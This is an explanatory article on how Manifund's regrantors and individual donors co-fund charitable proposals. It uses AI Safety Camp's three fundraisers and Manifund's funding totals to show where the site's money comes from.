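# Crowdfunding and co-funding by individual donors on Manifund

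## How individuals and regrantors fund the same proposal

Manifund is a website where people publicly request charitable funding and anyone can contribute. Austin Chen, a founder of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, started it in 2023, and a US charity formally named Manifold for Charity runs it. Manifund describes its open fundraising as a Kickstarter for nonprofits. Proposals range from biomedical research to animal welfare, but the site is known mostly for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

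Unlike ordinary crowdfunding sites, Manifund has regrantors, who each receive a budget, usually of other people's money, and grant it on their own judgement without committee approval. Manifund announced its first 14 regrantors in 2023, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Most of the money came from one anonymous donor. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Regrantors use the same pages as private individuals, and when both fund the same proposal, they are co-funding it.

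Donors gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects in 2026 up to November 1, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund's total since its founding is $18 million to 520 projects.

### From proposal to payment

An applicant writes a description, states the amounts they want and picks a deadline. Manifund will consider any project that benefits the public and that US law allows a charity to fund, and it checks the project later. The proposal is public throughout, which shuts out people who need privacy. In 2023 Manifund advised anyone with a sensitive project to apply to other funders. Because proposals are public, institutions can also reuse the text with little extra work from the applicant. For example, Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several large donors make grants in shared rounds, imports applications from Manifund.

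An applicant sets a minimum funding level and a funding goal, which is the larger total they would like to raise. The proposal lapses if it raises less than the minimum, but payment does not depend on reaching the goal. AI Safety Camp, a remote programme in which newcomers to the field work in teams on research projects, has raised money this way several times. Its coordinator, Remmelt Ellen, set a minimum of $20,000, a goal of $90,000 and a closing date of March 6, 2026 for *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. The camp's previous appeal, Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, became a live project and had raised $45,115 of its $300,000 goal.

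Applicants choose their own minimum and can set it low enough to be a formality. EA Philippines, a community group, set its minimum at $500 in a 2024 appeal. A higher minimum risks leaving the applicant with nothing. In an earlier fundraiser, AI Safety Camp told readers that it had $7,000 in offers, all of which would go back to the donors unless another $21,000 arrived.

Until a proposal goes live, the button beside it reads "Offer to donate". An offer is a pledge that Manifund collects only if the total reaches the minimum and the project wins approval; otherwise the donor gets the money back. Someone with a few hundred dollars to give is therefore partly guessing what other people will do. One donor wrote in the comments on Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* page that they could not see why other funders were staying away. The donor offered anyway, because the offer would take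 effect only if others put up about thirty times as much, which would make the lack of enthusiasm less of a worry.

Unlike Kickstarter backers, Manifund donors pay money into an account first, then make offers from the balance. In a 2024 discussion with possible donors, Austin Chen said they could pay by card or, for larger sums, by bank transfer, cryptocurrency or a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts). One reader objected that Kickstarter backers pay only if the project goes ahead, and that loading money in advance for a project that might never happen felt like a way to waste it. Chen replied that Manifund had not considered pledges without funds and would see whether the idea made sense. Donors still add money to an account before distributing it, according to Manifund's 2026 page *Ways to give*.

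When a proposal fails, a donor's offer appears to come back as a balance on the site, not as cash. The donor can offer it to another proposal or send it to one of a handful of outside charities on Manifund's *Donate* page, including The Humane League and Rethink Priorities. Donors who meant to give the money away regardless lose little, since they face only some delay and a narrower choice of where the money can go next. Those who would otherwise have kept the money have more reason to hesitate.

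While a proposal is still raising money, its page lists each offer with the funder's name, the amount and the date. Quirk's *Civitech Incubator*, for example, is a proposal from outside AI safety to recruit people for new civic-engagement projects. In early January 2026 its page listed one offer, made six days earlier by Chen, of $10,000, enough to cover the proposal's minimum. The list did not show whether the money was Chen's own or came from a regrantor's budget, and Chen has held such a budget as well as running the site. In cases like this, working out how much private individuals contribute requires other information.

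The comments are more informative than the list of amounts. Regrantors are supposed to explain each grant in writing. Private individuals can give without commenting, though former AI Safety Camp participants often described what the programme had done for them. Applicants answer in the same thread, so later visitors can read the doubts and replies together. Profiles are also public. Ellen's shows the current balance, total pending offers, and a dated list of gifts and withdrawals going back almost three years.

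A proposal that has reached its minimum receives the money only after the applicant signs a grant agreement and Manifund approves the grant. The Civitech proposal, for example, had reached its $10,000 minimum but was still a proposal, with 24 days left. Under Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, as it stood in July 2026, an offer counts as a recommendation to the charity, which "has not yet decided to give this grant" when the applicant signs. Staff then review the application and may refuse to send the money if the project does not fit the charity's mission. The charity has to keep the final decision because, under US tax rules, a donor can deduct a gift to a charity but not a gift to a private person.

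Manifund's review is narrow. In 2023 Manifund described it as a check that a grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the mission. In an older copy of the regranting rules, Manifund reserved the right to veto a grant for any reason but promised to defer strongly to the regrantor, with closer scrutiny when regrantors fund their own projects. A donor who arrives after approval can infer that the project is lawful and charitable, but approval is weak evidence that the project is good. To judge that, the donor has to look at who has offered money and what they wrote.

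The grantee also agrees not to spend the money on political campaigns, and needs written consent to change the project substantially. Manifund can ask for a progress report every six months and a final report. The grantee must return any unspent money, and Manifund can suspend payment or demand repayment if the grantee misleads it, stops work or breaks the terms. The agreement is between Manifund and the grantee alone, so a person who gave $50 and is unhappy with the result can complain in the comments but has no claim under the contract.

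Once Manifund approves, it credits the money to the grantee's account on the site, and the grantee withdraws it from there. Ellen's transaction list shows this for the 10th edition of the camp. Seventeen gifts, from $10 to $15,000, added up to $48,257, and the first withdrawal was for exactly that amount. Seven more gifts then came in one at a time, totaling $9,110, and the second withdrawal was for the same amount.

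Those seven gifts arrived after the project had gone live. At that stage the button reads "Donate", and each gift goes to the grantee's balance regardless of what other people do. Late donors give up the chance of a refund, but they know the project has already cleared its minimum and can read everything earlier funders wrote.

Manifund's staff have applied the rules with some flexibility. When the 10th edition of AI Safety Camp was about to miss its funding minimum, its organisers asked for two more weeks and got them. The founder behind *Ozempic for sleep*, a proposal to research ways of safely reducing sleep, found large outside funding and wanted to return everyone's personal donations. Manifund's team agreed to reverse them, although the project had already collected the money. Neither decision seems unreasonable. Still, staff can move a closing date, and donors can't count on a refund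 from a project that is already live.

### Three routes for an individual

The most direct way to take part is to choose a project and make an offer, or give if the project is already live. Donors decide alone and can give very little. Ellen's list includes several $10 gifts.

A donor can also let someone else choose what to fund by adding to a regrantor's budget. Donors can pick particular regrantors or give to a general pool, which Manifund uses to fund new regrantors and raise the budgets of those with good records. For the 2026 programme, they can also propose regrantors. Manifund doesn't let donors veto individual grants because it thinks the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without improving the grants much. Donors can see where the money goes and then decide whether to trust the same regrantor again.

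How much others can infer from a regrantor's budget depends on how the regrantor got it. Manifund chooses regrantors for their taste in projects, their capacity and the opportunities they come across, and it also accepts applications. In 2023 a commenter questioned why a Manifund employee close to Chen had a $50,000 budget. Chen replied that both of them had budgets mainly so that the people building the site would have to use it. The regrantors in that first round were unpaid volunteers. Under its plans for 2026, Manifund would base budgets partly on results. With $2 million, it proposed to start 10 to 15 people at $100,000 each and give more to those making exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others.

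Since the 2026 programme, someone with at least $50,000 to donate in the year can become a self-funded regrantor, granting their own money through Manifund. Manifund promotes this mainly as a way to have the paperwork handled. Many grants in AI safety go to people or young groups that are not registered charities, and most donor-advised funds pay only established charities. Manifund acts as a fiscal sponsor, meaning that it receives the money as a charity and passes it on to a recipient that is not one. It also gets the agreement signed and sends the payment. It can arrange investments in companies and loans to them, with any proceeds generally going back to the regrantor's Manifund account.

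Self-funding makes the title "regrantor" less informative. When a regrantor spends other people's money, somebody has already judged that person worth trusting with it. A self-funded regrantor may know the field just as well, but the title alone doesn't show that. Some budgets will probably combine both kinds of money, because Manifund has asked regrantors who work at AI companies, and who now have more money of their own, to cover part of their budgets themselves. The money they contribute is private, even when it appears on a proposal under a regrantor's name.

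### Fees and tax

Manifund's standard charge is 5%, which it describes on its page for donors as a cut of all donations. It says it does not raise its running costs separately because it wants to find out if donors do not think the service is worth the price. For the general regranting pool, however, Manifund says that it may use up to 5%, and for the 2026 programme it asks donors to contribute 5% to its operating budget.

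It is less clear whether Manifund takes a fee from gifts to a single project. The 10th edition's organisers withdrew the full sum of the gifts on Ellen's list, so Manifund took nothing between the recorded gift and the payout. But it could still have charged the donors when they paid money in, and those payouts date from the site's first year or so, so its practice may have changed. The fee would be $50 on a $1,000 gift. Bank charges and currency conversion can also reduce the amount the grantee receives.

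Donors in the United States can deduct gifts to Manifund because Manifold for Charity is a registered 501(c)(3) charity. Manifund does not promise that donors elsewhere can do the same. Grantees may owe income tax on the money, and Manifund will not increase a grant to cover it, so applicants who expect a tax bill have to allow for it when setting their minimum funding amount.

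## AI Safety Camp's three public fundraisers

AI Safety Camp has asked the public for money on Manifund in three successive winters, for its tenth, eleventh and twelfth editions. Ellen's public transaction list covers all three fundraisers, so the money is easier to trace than for most projects on the site.

The camp began in 2018 and by the end of 2023 had run eight editions, with 74 teams and 251 participants. Under its current format, people with a project in mind apply to be research leads. The organisers help them improve their plans, and each lead then interviews applicants and picks a team. Teams work from mid-January to mid-April, usually alongside a job or a degree. The camp doesn't pay for venues or flights, so nearly all its costs are organisers' salaries and participants' stipends.

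### Why the camp turned to the public

The camp used to rely on grants, and some of that money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were major donors to AI safety until it collapsed in November 2022. The bankruptcy estate could demand charitable gifts back, so the camp froze $255,000, according to the edition 10 proposal on Manifund. In June 2023 the organisers had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two, Linda Linsefors and Ellen, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but they could spend it only on participants' stipends.

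The usual funders were not stepping in. One person had evaluated the camp for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants in AI safety. He told the organisers that he was too busy to look again, and guessed that he would not be very interested in most of their projects or in the part of the programme that aims to stop the development of uncontrollable AI. The organisers had not applied to the main programmes of Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest grantmaker, because they thought the camp did not fit those programmes. They also admitted that they had spent little time explaining their views to funders.

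### The first appeal: edition 10

The organisers published their case for funding in December 2023, with two budgets. The smaller, $58,000, would pay two organisers $7,000 a month each for four months. They could start the projects but not support the teams afterwards, and participants would not be paid. The larger, $313,000, would cover three organisers for six months and $185,000 in stipends. If they raised an amount between the two, they would do something in between. The minimum on Manifund was $28,000, lower than either budget. Linsefors thought Ellen had chosen it hoping that money would also come from other channels.

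A month later, on January 24, Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors (2024) reported in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that five people had offered $7,000 on Manifund and another donor had given €5,000 directly. With $28,000, they thought they might manage a minimal camp, in which they would spend two and a half months getting research leads started and then leave the leads to run the rest. With less, they would have to find other work, which would probably end the camp. If they raised only $28,000, Linsefors expected to quit after one more edition.

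Manifund's staff gave the appeal two extra weeks, which helped it survive. In February, Ellen told a donor that the next edition would run.

Ellen's profile lists 35 gifts to edition 10, totaling $68,463. The first 17, which Ellen withdrew together, totaled $48,257 and included two gifts of $15,000. Without those two, the first payout would have been $18,257, and even with the $9,110 that arrived after the project went live, the total would have been $633 short of the minimum. Either one would have been enough to reach it. The nine small gifts in the first payout totaled $1,215.

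The list does not show who offered money first. Its oldest entry is one of the $15,000 gifts, but offers had reached only $7,000 by January 24, so Manifund evidently did not record these gifts in the order people offered them.

When Chen approved the project on Manifund, he praised the organisers for raising money from many members of the effective altruism community (people who try to work out where giving does the most good) instead of relying on one large donation from an established funder. The project did have many donors, but the two largest gifts made up 62% of the money Ellen first withdrew and 44% of the final total. Gifts of $1,000 to $5,000 made up more than half of the total, which did not happen again in the later appeals.

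At first the donations paid for the organisers' time. By Ellen's second withdrawal they totalled $57,367, almost exactly the lower budget, and the organisers wrote in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* that the campaign had raised just enough to pay the two of them for one more camp. In about July 2024, Ellen announced that they had found funds for edition 10 salaries and for back pay. Part of the money donated in January for the two salaries was now available for some stipends and a third organiser on trial.

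Ellen's final report put the cost of edition 10 at $189,000, made up of $110,000 for three organisers' salaries, $76,000 for stipends, and $3,000 for software and reimbursements. According to *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, a 2025 post by a former participant, the camp offered $1,000 each to 42 people from low-income countries and turned down 81 other requests. Research leads could claim $1,500.

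The Manifund gifts kept the camp alive when nobody else would pay the organisers, but they equalled only 36% of the edition's cost. In December 2024 Ellen listed the camp's income over the previous twelve months as $65,500 from Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from SFF's speculation grantors, people to whom SFF gives budgets for quick grants. Manifund donors had therefore supplied nearly two-thirds of the new money. Nothing else on the list is large enough to be the salary money that appeared in July, so the camp was probably drawing on funds it already held.

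### The second appeal: edition 11

Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) opened the next appeal with *Funding Case* on December 23, 2024, just before edition 10 began. Robert Kralisch had taken over the technical research projects, and Linsefors was about to step back to an advisory role.

This time the organisers set out four funding levels. For $15,000 they would support ten projects without running a full camp. For $40,000 they would run an edition with 25 projects. For $70,000 they could add a third organiser and run 35 projects, and $300,000 would cover stipends for 40 projects. The camp had about $21,000 left over from earlier editions, so the $40,000 level would provide $30,500 for each of two organisers. Stipends accounted for $230,000 of the top figure. Linsefors agreed with a reader that stipends were the least cost-effective part of the budget, which was why they were funded last.

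Manifund enforced only the lowest level, so donors could not make their money conditional on a full edition being funded. If the appeal had stopped at $25,000, the organisers would have received the money and decided how to use it. The edition 10 appeal had two budgets, but Manifund likewise enforced only the $28,000 figure.

The appeal was due to close on February 1, 2025, and at one point in January it stood at about $6,000. Chen, who gave $1,000, asked publicly why support seemed lower than the year before. Linsefors replied that the appeal was not obviously doing worse than the previous one had at the same time of year, and Ellen thought donations were coming in faster. They were probably right, since the first appeal had only $7,000 in offers by late January.

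On Ellen's list, the first 17 gifts to edition 11 total $7,980, about half the minimum. The next gift, of $12,020, brings the total to exactly $20,000, and the one after that, of $20,000, brings it to exactly $40,000, the stated price of a full edition. Even if Manifund recorded these gifts out of order, 19 gifts of such uneven sizes are unlikely to add up to that figure by accident.

At least one large donor seems to have watched the running total and given enough to bring it to a chosen level. The $20,000 gift equals the sum of all earlier gifts, which would fit a private arrangement to match other donations, though nobody has described one. Either way, someone apparently wanted to reach $40,000, even though Manifund would have released the money at $15,000. Without the two large gifts, every donor would have got their money back.

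Six more gifts, totalling $5,185, followed over the next year or so. In about November 2025, a former participant gave $5,000 of this, having already given $500 to the same appeal and €5,000 directly in January 2024. The final total was $45,185, or 15% of the goal. By the organisers' estimate, this was enough to pay two organisers, with nothing left for a third or for stipends. The edition went ahead, and by early 2026 the organisers counted eleven editions.

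### The third appeal: edition 12 and the SFF match

By then SFF had resumed funding the camp. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*, an entry in an online database of grants, lists $90,000 from SFF's 2025 round and a further matching pledge of $110,000, and names Tallinn as the source of the money. A matching pledge is paid only to the extent that other people donate.

The organisers' first argument in their third appeal was the match. Ellen said SFF would match donations dollar for dollar until March 31, 2026. Donors had to email the camp a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them to confirm their eligibility. As of January 24, 2026, nobody had offered anything on Manifund, but only $90,000 of the match remained, presumably because donors had used the other $20,000 by giving elsewhere.

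There were now two funding levels. Funding of up to $126,000 would cover salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Funding of up to $180,000 would let the organisers plan further ahead and look for another colleague. The Manifund goal of $90,000 was half the higher figure, so the levels seem to include SFF's contribution. Manifund again enforced only the $20,000 minimum.

Around February a donor gave $40,000, twice the minimum, and four small gifts over the following weeks added $290. A later version of the appeal put the remaining match at $50,000, which was $40,000 less than before. SFF probably matched the large gift, in which case the donor was not SFF itself. If so, SFF's share, which is not on Ellen's list, must have reached the camp by another route, and the third appeal raised about $80,000, more than either of the first two, from far fewer gifts. The match may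 have persuaded the large donor, but they have not said so publicly.

By late 2026 Ellen had withdrawn $29,050 since the $40,000 gift arrived, and the account still held $13,021. That balance equals the gifts to the three editions minus all of Ellen's withdrawals, so the list appears to be complete.

### The gifts compared

| | Edition 10 | Edition 11 | Edition 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum funding | $28,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
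| Total raised | $68,463 | $45,185 | $40,290 |
| Number of gifts | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| Large gifts ($10,000 or more) | 2 (44%) | 2 (71%) | 1 (99%) |
| Gifts of $1,000 to $5,000 | 14 (54%) | 4 (24%) | 0 |
| Small gifts (under $1,000) | 19 (3%) | 19 (5%) | 4 (1%) |

The three fundraisers brought in $153,938 from 65 gifts. The number of donors was somewhat smaller because some people gave more than once. The 42 small gifts totaled $4,276, less than 3% of the money, and all three fundraisers would have reached their minimum without the small gifts.

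The middle row of gifts changed most, falling from $36,642 to $11,000 and then to nothing. A reader commenting on *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising* warned that the organisers could not keep telling donors that each camp might be the last. Such appeals may partly explain the drop, since a donor who gave $2,000 to save the camp in 2024 might reasonably have expected it not to need saving again. Some supporters also gave elsewhere, including a former participant who told the organisers about donating on another platform.

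The donors of the five large gifts are not publicly known. Ellen's list has no names, and no one who commented on the edition 11 page had given $12,020 or $20,000. Regrantors are supposed to explain their grants in writing, so the lack of comments from those donors is weak evidence that the money was private. For edition 10, the two $15,000 gifts add up to the $30,000 that the camp received from SFF's speculation grantors, but Ellen counted that money separately from the Manifund total. One early supporter of that appeal wrote of making a "seed grant", which sounds like a regrantor, but did not state the amount.

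Private individuals gave at most a third of the total if all five gifts were regrantor money, but they may have given nearly all of it if none was.

### Whether the camp deserved the money

While the organisers were fundraising, people publicly debated whether funders had been right to reject the camp. The most specific criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community discusses its work. Habryka had evaluated the camp for LTFF, mainly by looking at the research leads for an upcoming edition and their teams. In a comment reposted beneath *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, he wrote that he "felt unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads". He had considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

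Habryka was happy with LTFF's earlier grants to the camp, but he thought its research leads had become markedly worse than in past years. He therefore expected much less of the camps after 2021 and did not want to judge them by the record of the earlier ones. Ellen's reply suggests that Habryka was also the unnamed evaluator in the edition 10 proposal, who had assessed the camp for both SFF and LTFF. If so, the two funders' apparent loss of interest largely reflected one person's opinion.

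Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most popular comment. Kwa was less certain, but thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. The camp now had to compete with MATS, a selective programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, and Kwa expected the best people to go there. Kwa also noticed that only two of the papers on the camp's list were published after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and the other in a conference workshop.

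Linsefors answered that the camp had a different aim from MATS. MATS has to make the most of a few well-known mentors, whereas the camp takes people who have a reasonable plan and time to lead a project, so it can be much larger. Anyone who thought only MATS was worth running had to believe that it never rejected anyone worth training, and some of the camp's participants had later gone on to MATS. Linsefors added that the papers were only the direct output of the projects, and that most of the benefit came from what people learned and did afterwards. This seems right, but it makes the camp harder to judge, because almost any publication record would be consistent with it.

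Most of the defence came from former participants. The donor of the €5,000, by then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought there was a good chance they would never have entered the field without the camp, and counted four alumni on a team of six. JJ Hepburn, who went on to help organise a later edition, estimated that starting full-time work in AI safety would have taken at least 18 months longer without it. Marius Hobbhahn, who had done both the camp and MATS, found MATS more useful but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 at the camp and, at a guess, $50,000 at MATS. Those figures make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper.

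Testimony like this is weak evidence because people whose careers took off are more likely to give it. Linsefors mentioned one participant from the previous edition who regretted joining and felt the time would have been better spent on other things.

The organisers had hoped to settle the question with numbers, so they paid the research firm Arb $10,000 for a study. Holton and Yagudin (2024) published *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* in January 2024, while the appeal for edition 10 was still running. It attempts to count the people who became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

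The study followed 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it, excluding their camp projects. Eight of the 21, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field. In a survey, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal, but only about a tenth of all participants replied. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone else, the rate would be 1.6%. Holton estimated the rate at 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

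Holton and Yagudin estimated the cost per new researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and annual spending of $60,000 to $300,000, the range the organisers had proposed. This gives $6,000 to $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, they calculated that LTFF's grants to people learning to do AI safety research averaged $53,000 for a year. Using edition 10's spending of $189,000 in the same formula gives $19,000 to $38,000, so the middle estimates still look reasonable on cost.

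The conversion rate is the weaker part. Eight cases out of 101 are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and the eight might have entered the field anyway. Many readers also worried about the evaluation's independence. Arb's two directors had attended the camp and had friends in the community, and the organisers saw the report before publication. Holton, who led the work, had no connection with the camp, and Ellen and Linsefors said they had asked for an honest evaluation. Ellen agreed that the arrangement was a reason to take the results with a grain of salt.

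A bigger problem is that the study did not cover the recent camps, which were the ones Habryka doubted. He had praised the earlier ones. The researchers chose editions four to six because enough time had passed to see what became of the participants, and the newer format, with many more projects and less established leads, came later. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, similarly objected that the camps had differed too much to be evaluated as one thing. Even a reliable count of new researchers would be little evidence of how good they were. Kwa argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so the number of researchers is a poor measure.

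Holton and Yagudin were cautious about the value of a new researcher, writing that training more people will not advance the field if it is short of money rather than people. In their appeal for edition 11, the organisers conceded that AI safety's bottlenecks had moved towards paying salaries and managing organisations. They still argued for continuing the programme, because restarting it after the staff had left would cost more than keeping it running.

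The dispute also concerned Ellen, who believes that advanced AI cannot be made safe and accepts only projects that aim to restrict or stop its development. The other organisers choose the rest. In January 2025 Ellen wrote that the camp had hosted about five such projects in 2024 and was hosting about five again in 2025, compared with roughly five times as many others. Kwa questioned Ellen's judgment of research because Ellen had repeatedly shared another writer's arguments on the subject, which Kwa thought almost certainly unsound. Ellen defended the arguments but conceded that he should not have shared some of the posts, which were too unpolished and guided readers poorly through the reasoning.

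Peter Barnett, who had attended in 2021 and thought the camp was probably good overall, worried that careless advocacy could make people in AI safety look uninformed, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual some of these views were. Ellen replied that he had scoped each project carefully and had allowed the most doubtful one only after its leader recruited people experienced in policy communication. When the second appeal opened, several critics said that Ellen's involvement was their main reason for not giving. One of them would otherwise have considered covering the whole shortfall. Linsefors answered that the camp had survived because of Ellen, who had stayed while other organisers came and went and had done most of the fundraising.

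In a comment on the edition 11 page, a project lead from a recent edition said the camp had been very valuable to them but should filter projects more. Linsefors replied that every project already needed a plausible account of how it would reduce the risk from AI. Projects that met this standard did not compete with each other for places, and Linsefors expected people to disagree strongly about which ones were useless. Habryka, by contrast, had wanted a group of projects he would have chosen himself.

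*Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising* describes the camp's track record as excellent. It attributes the fundraising trouble to the way the organisers presented the camp and to funders being unable to pay for technical research without also supporting advocacy. Ellen did not want the organisers to split into factions raising money for themselves. They each spent at least half their time running the whole programme, so he thought it made little sense to earmark their pay. Yet the edition 10 proposal had told donors, "We can earmark your money for whatever you want", and the edition 11 appeal offered anyone giving more than $15,000 a say in what to fund. On Manifund, someone with $100 who liked the technical projects but disliked the campaigning could only fund both or neither.

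## How much comes from regrantors, large donors and small donors

Manifund seems to have published a breakdown of regrantor and private money only for 2023. For later years, the split has to be worked out by taking the total donated through the site and subtracting donations from accounts whose owners are known.

### Manifund's figures for 2023

Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects in its first year, according to its review of that year. Grants made up $2.012 million of this, and $45,000 went through impact certificates, which are shares in a project that pay investors if it later wins a prize. People who were not regrantors supplied $95,000 of the grant money and $40,000 of the certificate money, so regrantors supplied about 95% of the grant money.

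About 40 individuals gave the $95,000, an average of nearly $2,400 each, but the amounts were very uneven. Manifund thanked its ten largest individual donors, who gave between $4,000 and $25,000, with four giving more than $10,000. Their donations add up to $100,740, more than the total attributed to all 40 people, so the list presumably includes investments in certificates. The top ten gave three-quarters of the full $135,000 of outside money. Everybody else gave about $34,000, less than 2% of what projects received that year.

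Lantern Bioworks, a company developing bacteria to prevent tooth decay, raised $40,600 from eight private individuals and two regrantors. Manifund provided $40,000 of this through the regrantors' budgets, so the eight individuals apparently gave about $600 between them. MATS, a training programme, raised $190,000 from six private donors and two regrantors, one of whom gave $150,000.

Manifund had hoped that good grants would lead other people to add to regrantors' budgets. Very little of the money from individuals went to those budgets, so regrantor money in 2023 did not come mainly from small donors. Manifund's anonymous donor financed only the larger budgets, and Manifund paid for the smaller ones mainly from a grant it had received.

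### The same subtraction for 2025 and 2026

Manifund's users gave about $5.9 million to 144 projects in calendar 2025, and had already passed that figure by November 1 of the following year. The $2 million that Manifund attributes to regrantors "in 2025" covers a grantmaking cycle that ran from April 2025 to June 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which lists all 146 grants in the cycle by month. Grants made between April and December 2025 add up to $1.14 million, and those made between January and June 2026 to $0.84 million, so subtracting the whole $2 million from the 2025 total would understate what other donors gave that year.

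Two periods are still missing: January to March 2025, which the index for this cycle leaves out, and the months after June 2026. Regrantors had given $5.1 million in all by June 2026. Subtracting the latest cycle and the roughly $1.9 million from 2023 leaves about $1.2 million for the 15 months from January 2024 to March 2025, or roughly $0.24 million a quarter at an even pace. Regrantors don't give at an even pace, so the true figure for the missing quarter could easily be a couple of hundred thousand dollars higher. Judging by Manifund's later all-time figure of $5.64 million through regrantors, they gave about another $0.5 million after June 2026.

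The largest other account to remove is that of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which JueYan Zhang started in 2023 to fill urgent gaps in AI safety funding. It pools money from several donors. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* puts its giving on the site at $4,602,568 to 46 projects since 2024. This includes $1.75 million in 17 grants in 2025 and $2.77 million in 28 grants in 2026 up to November 1.

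| | 2025 | 2026 to November 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Donated through Manifund | $5.9M | $7.05M |
| Regrantors, from dated grants | $1.14M | $0.84M |
| Regrantors, estimate for missing months | $0.24M | $0.5M |
| AISTOF | $1.75M | $2.77M |
| Everything else | $2.8M (47%) | $2.9M (41%) |

Regrantors' share fell from 95% of grants in 2023 to between a fifth and a quarter of the money in both later years, though the amount they gave changed much less. Most of the growth in total funding came from AISTOF and whichever donors make up the table's bottom row.

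AISTOF is also privately funded. In an unfinished and now outdated note, Manifold (2025) described AISTOF's backers as people who donate between $100,000 and $10 million a year. So individual donors, broadly defined, provided most of the money that moved through Manifund in 2025. But AISTOF, not its donors, chose the projects, and its average grant on the site was about $100,000.

### What else is in the remainder

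The bottom row is a very high upper limit on what small donors gave, because it includes any large gift from a private person, such as the $40,000 that one donor gave to AI Safety Camp's twelfth edition. It also includes funding rounds that use Manifund to pay grantees. The largest of these in 2026 was probably grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed under Manifund. One donor provided its first $1 million, which went to 33 of 581 applicants, an average of $30,303 each. The Falcon Fund, a $500,000 call for proposals led by a regrantor, had paid $163,000 to three projects by November 1. If Manifund's 2026 total includes both rounds, removing them reduces the remainder from $2.9 million to about $1.7 million, a quarter of the year's money. Some of the Falcon Fund's grants may already be in the estimate for regrantors, in which case this subtracts slightly too much.

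The size of other items is harder to determine. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had Manifund handle payments for later rounds of his grants programme. The figures may also include investments in companies, and it is unclear which row self-funded regrantors belong in.

The remainder could also be too small, because AISTOF does more than make grants. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* mentions investments by Zhang of $400,000 and $350,000 in two companies, Equistamp and Seldon, and a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch. If AISTOF's account includes these deals but Manifund's figure for donations does not, the subtraction takes away up to $1.15 million too much.

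### The projects that regrantors backed most

The eight projects that received the most regrantor money in the 2025 cycle give some idea of whether regrantors and private individuals fund the same projects, which the totals cannot show.

| Project | From regrantors | Raised in all | From others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (research on the transition to superintelligent AI) | $365K | $365K | $0 |
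| Lyptus Research (a new AI safety group in Sydney) | $150K | $150K | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135K | $238K | $103K |
| Apart Research | $115K | $135K | $20K |
| Feature film about people gradually losing control to AI | $100K | $100K | $0 |
| AI Digest (interactive explainers about AI) | $97K | $98K | $1K |
| Acausal research (how AI systems should treat agents they cannot contact) | $80K | $80K | $0 |
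| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70K | $70K | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1.11M** | **$1.24M** | **$0.12M** |

Regrantors supplied 90% of the money. Five of the eight projects raised nothing from anyone else, to the nearest thousand dollars, and Lightcone received more than four-fifths of what other donors gave.

Forethought is the clearest case of funding by regrantors. Five of them gave all of its Manifund money in February 2026. Neel Nanda, who had asked Forethought to apply, gave $200,000. The other four then gave $100,000, $50,000, $10,000 and $5,000, assuming the index lists gifts within a month in order. Anyone could give as little as $10, but the page worked more like a public record of regrantors' decisions than a fundraiser.

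Ranking projects by regrantor money tends to select those funded mostly by regrantors, so 90% would be far too high for the site as a whole. Some large projects got only a small share of their money from the cycle's grants. The documentary *Making God*, about the risks of AI, had raised $204,000 by the middle of 2025, only $10,000 of it from those grants. The other $194,000 may include AISTOF money, earlier regrants or large private gifts. All of these count as outside money in the table, so it's possible that none of the outside money came from small donors.

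Ten of the regrantors' 146 grants were for $50,000 or more and made up $845,000 of the cycle's $2 million. The median grant was between $6,000 and $7,000, and at least 17 were under $1,000.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Many people use its services every week, and it drew more small gifts than any other project whose list of gifts is readable. The list on Oliver Habryka's Manifund profile, which runs to about spring 2025, contains 89 gifts to Lightcone, including one from Habryka. They total $82,005, against a goal of $1 million.

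| Size of gift | Number | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or more | 3 | $47,728 | 58% |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 9 | $21,040 | 26% |
| Under $1,000 | 77 | $13,237 | 16% |

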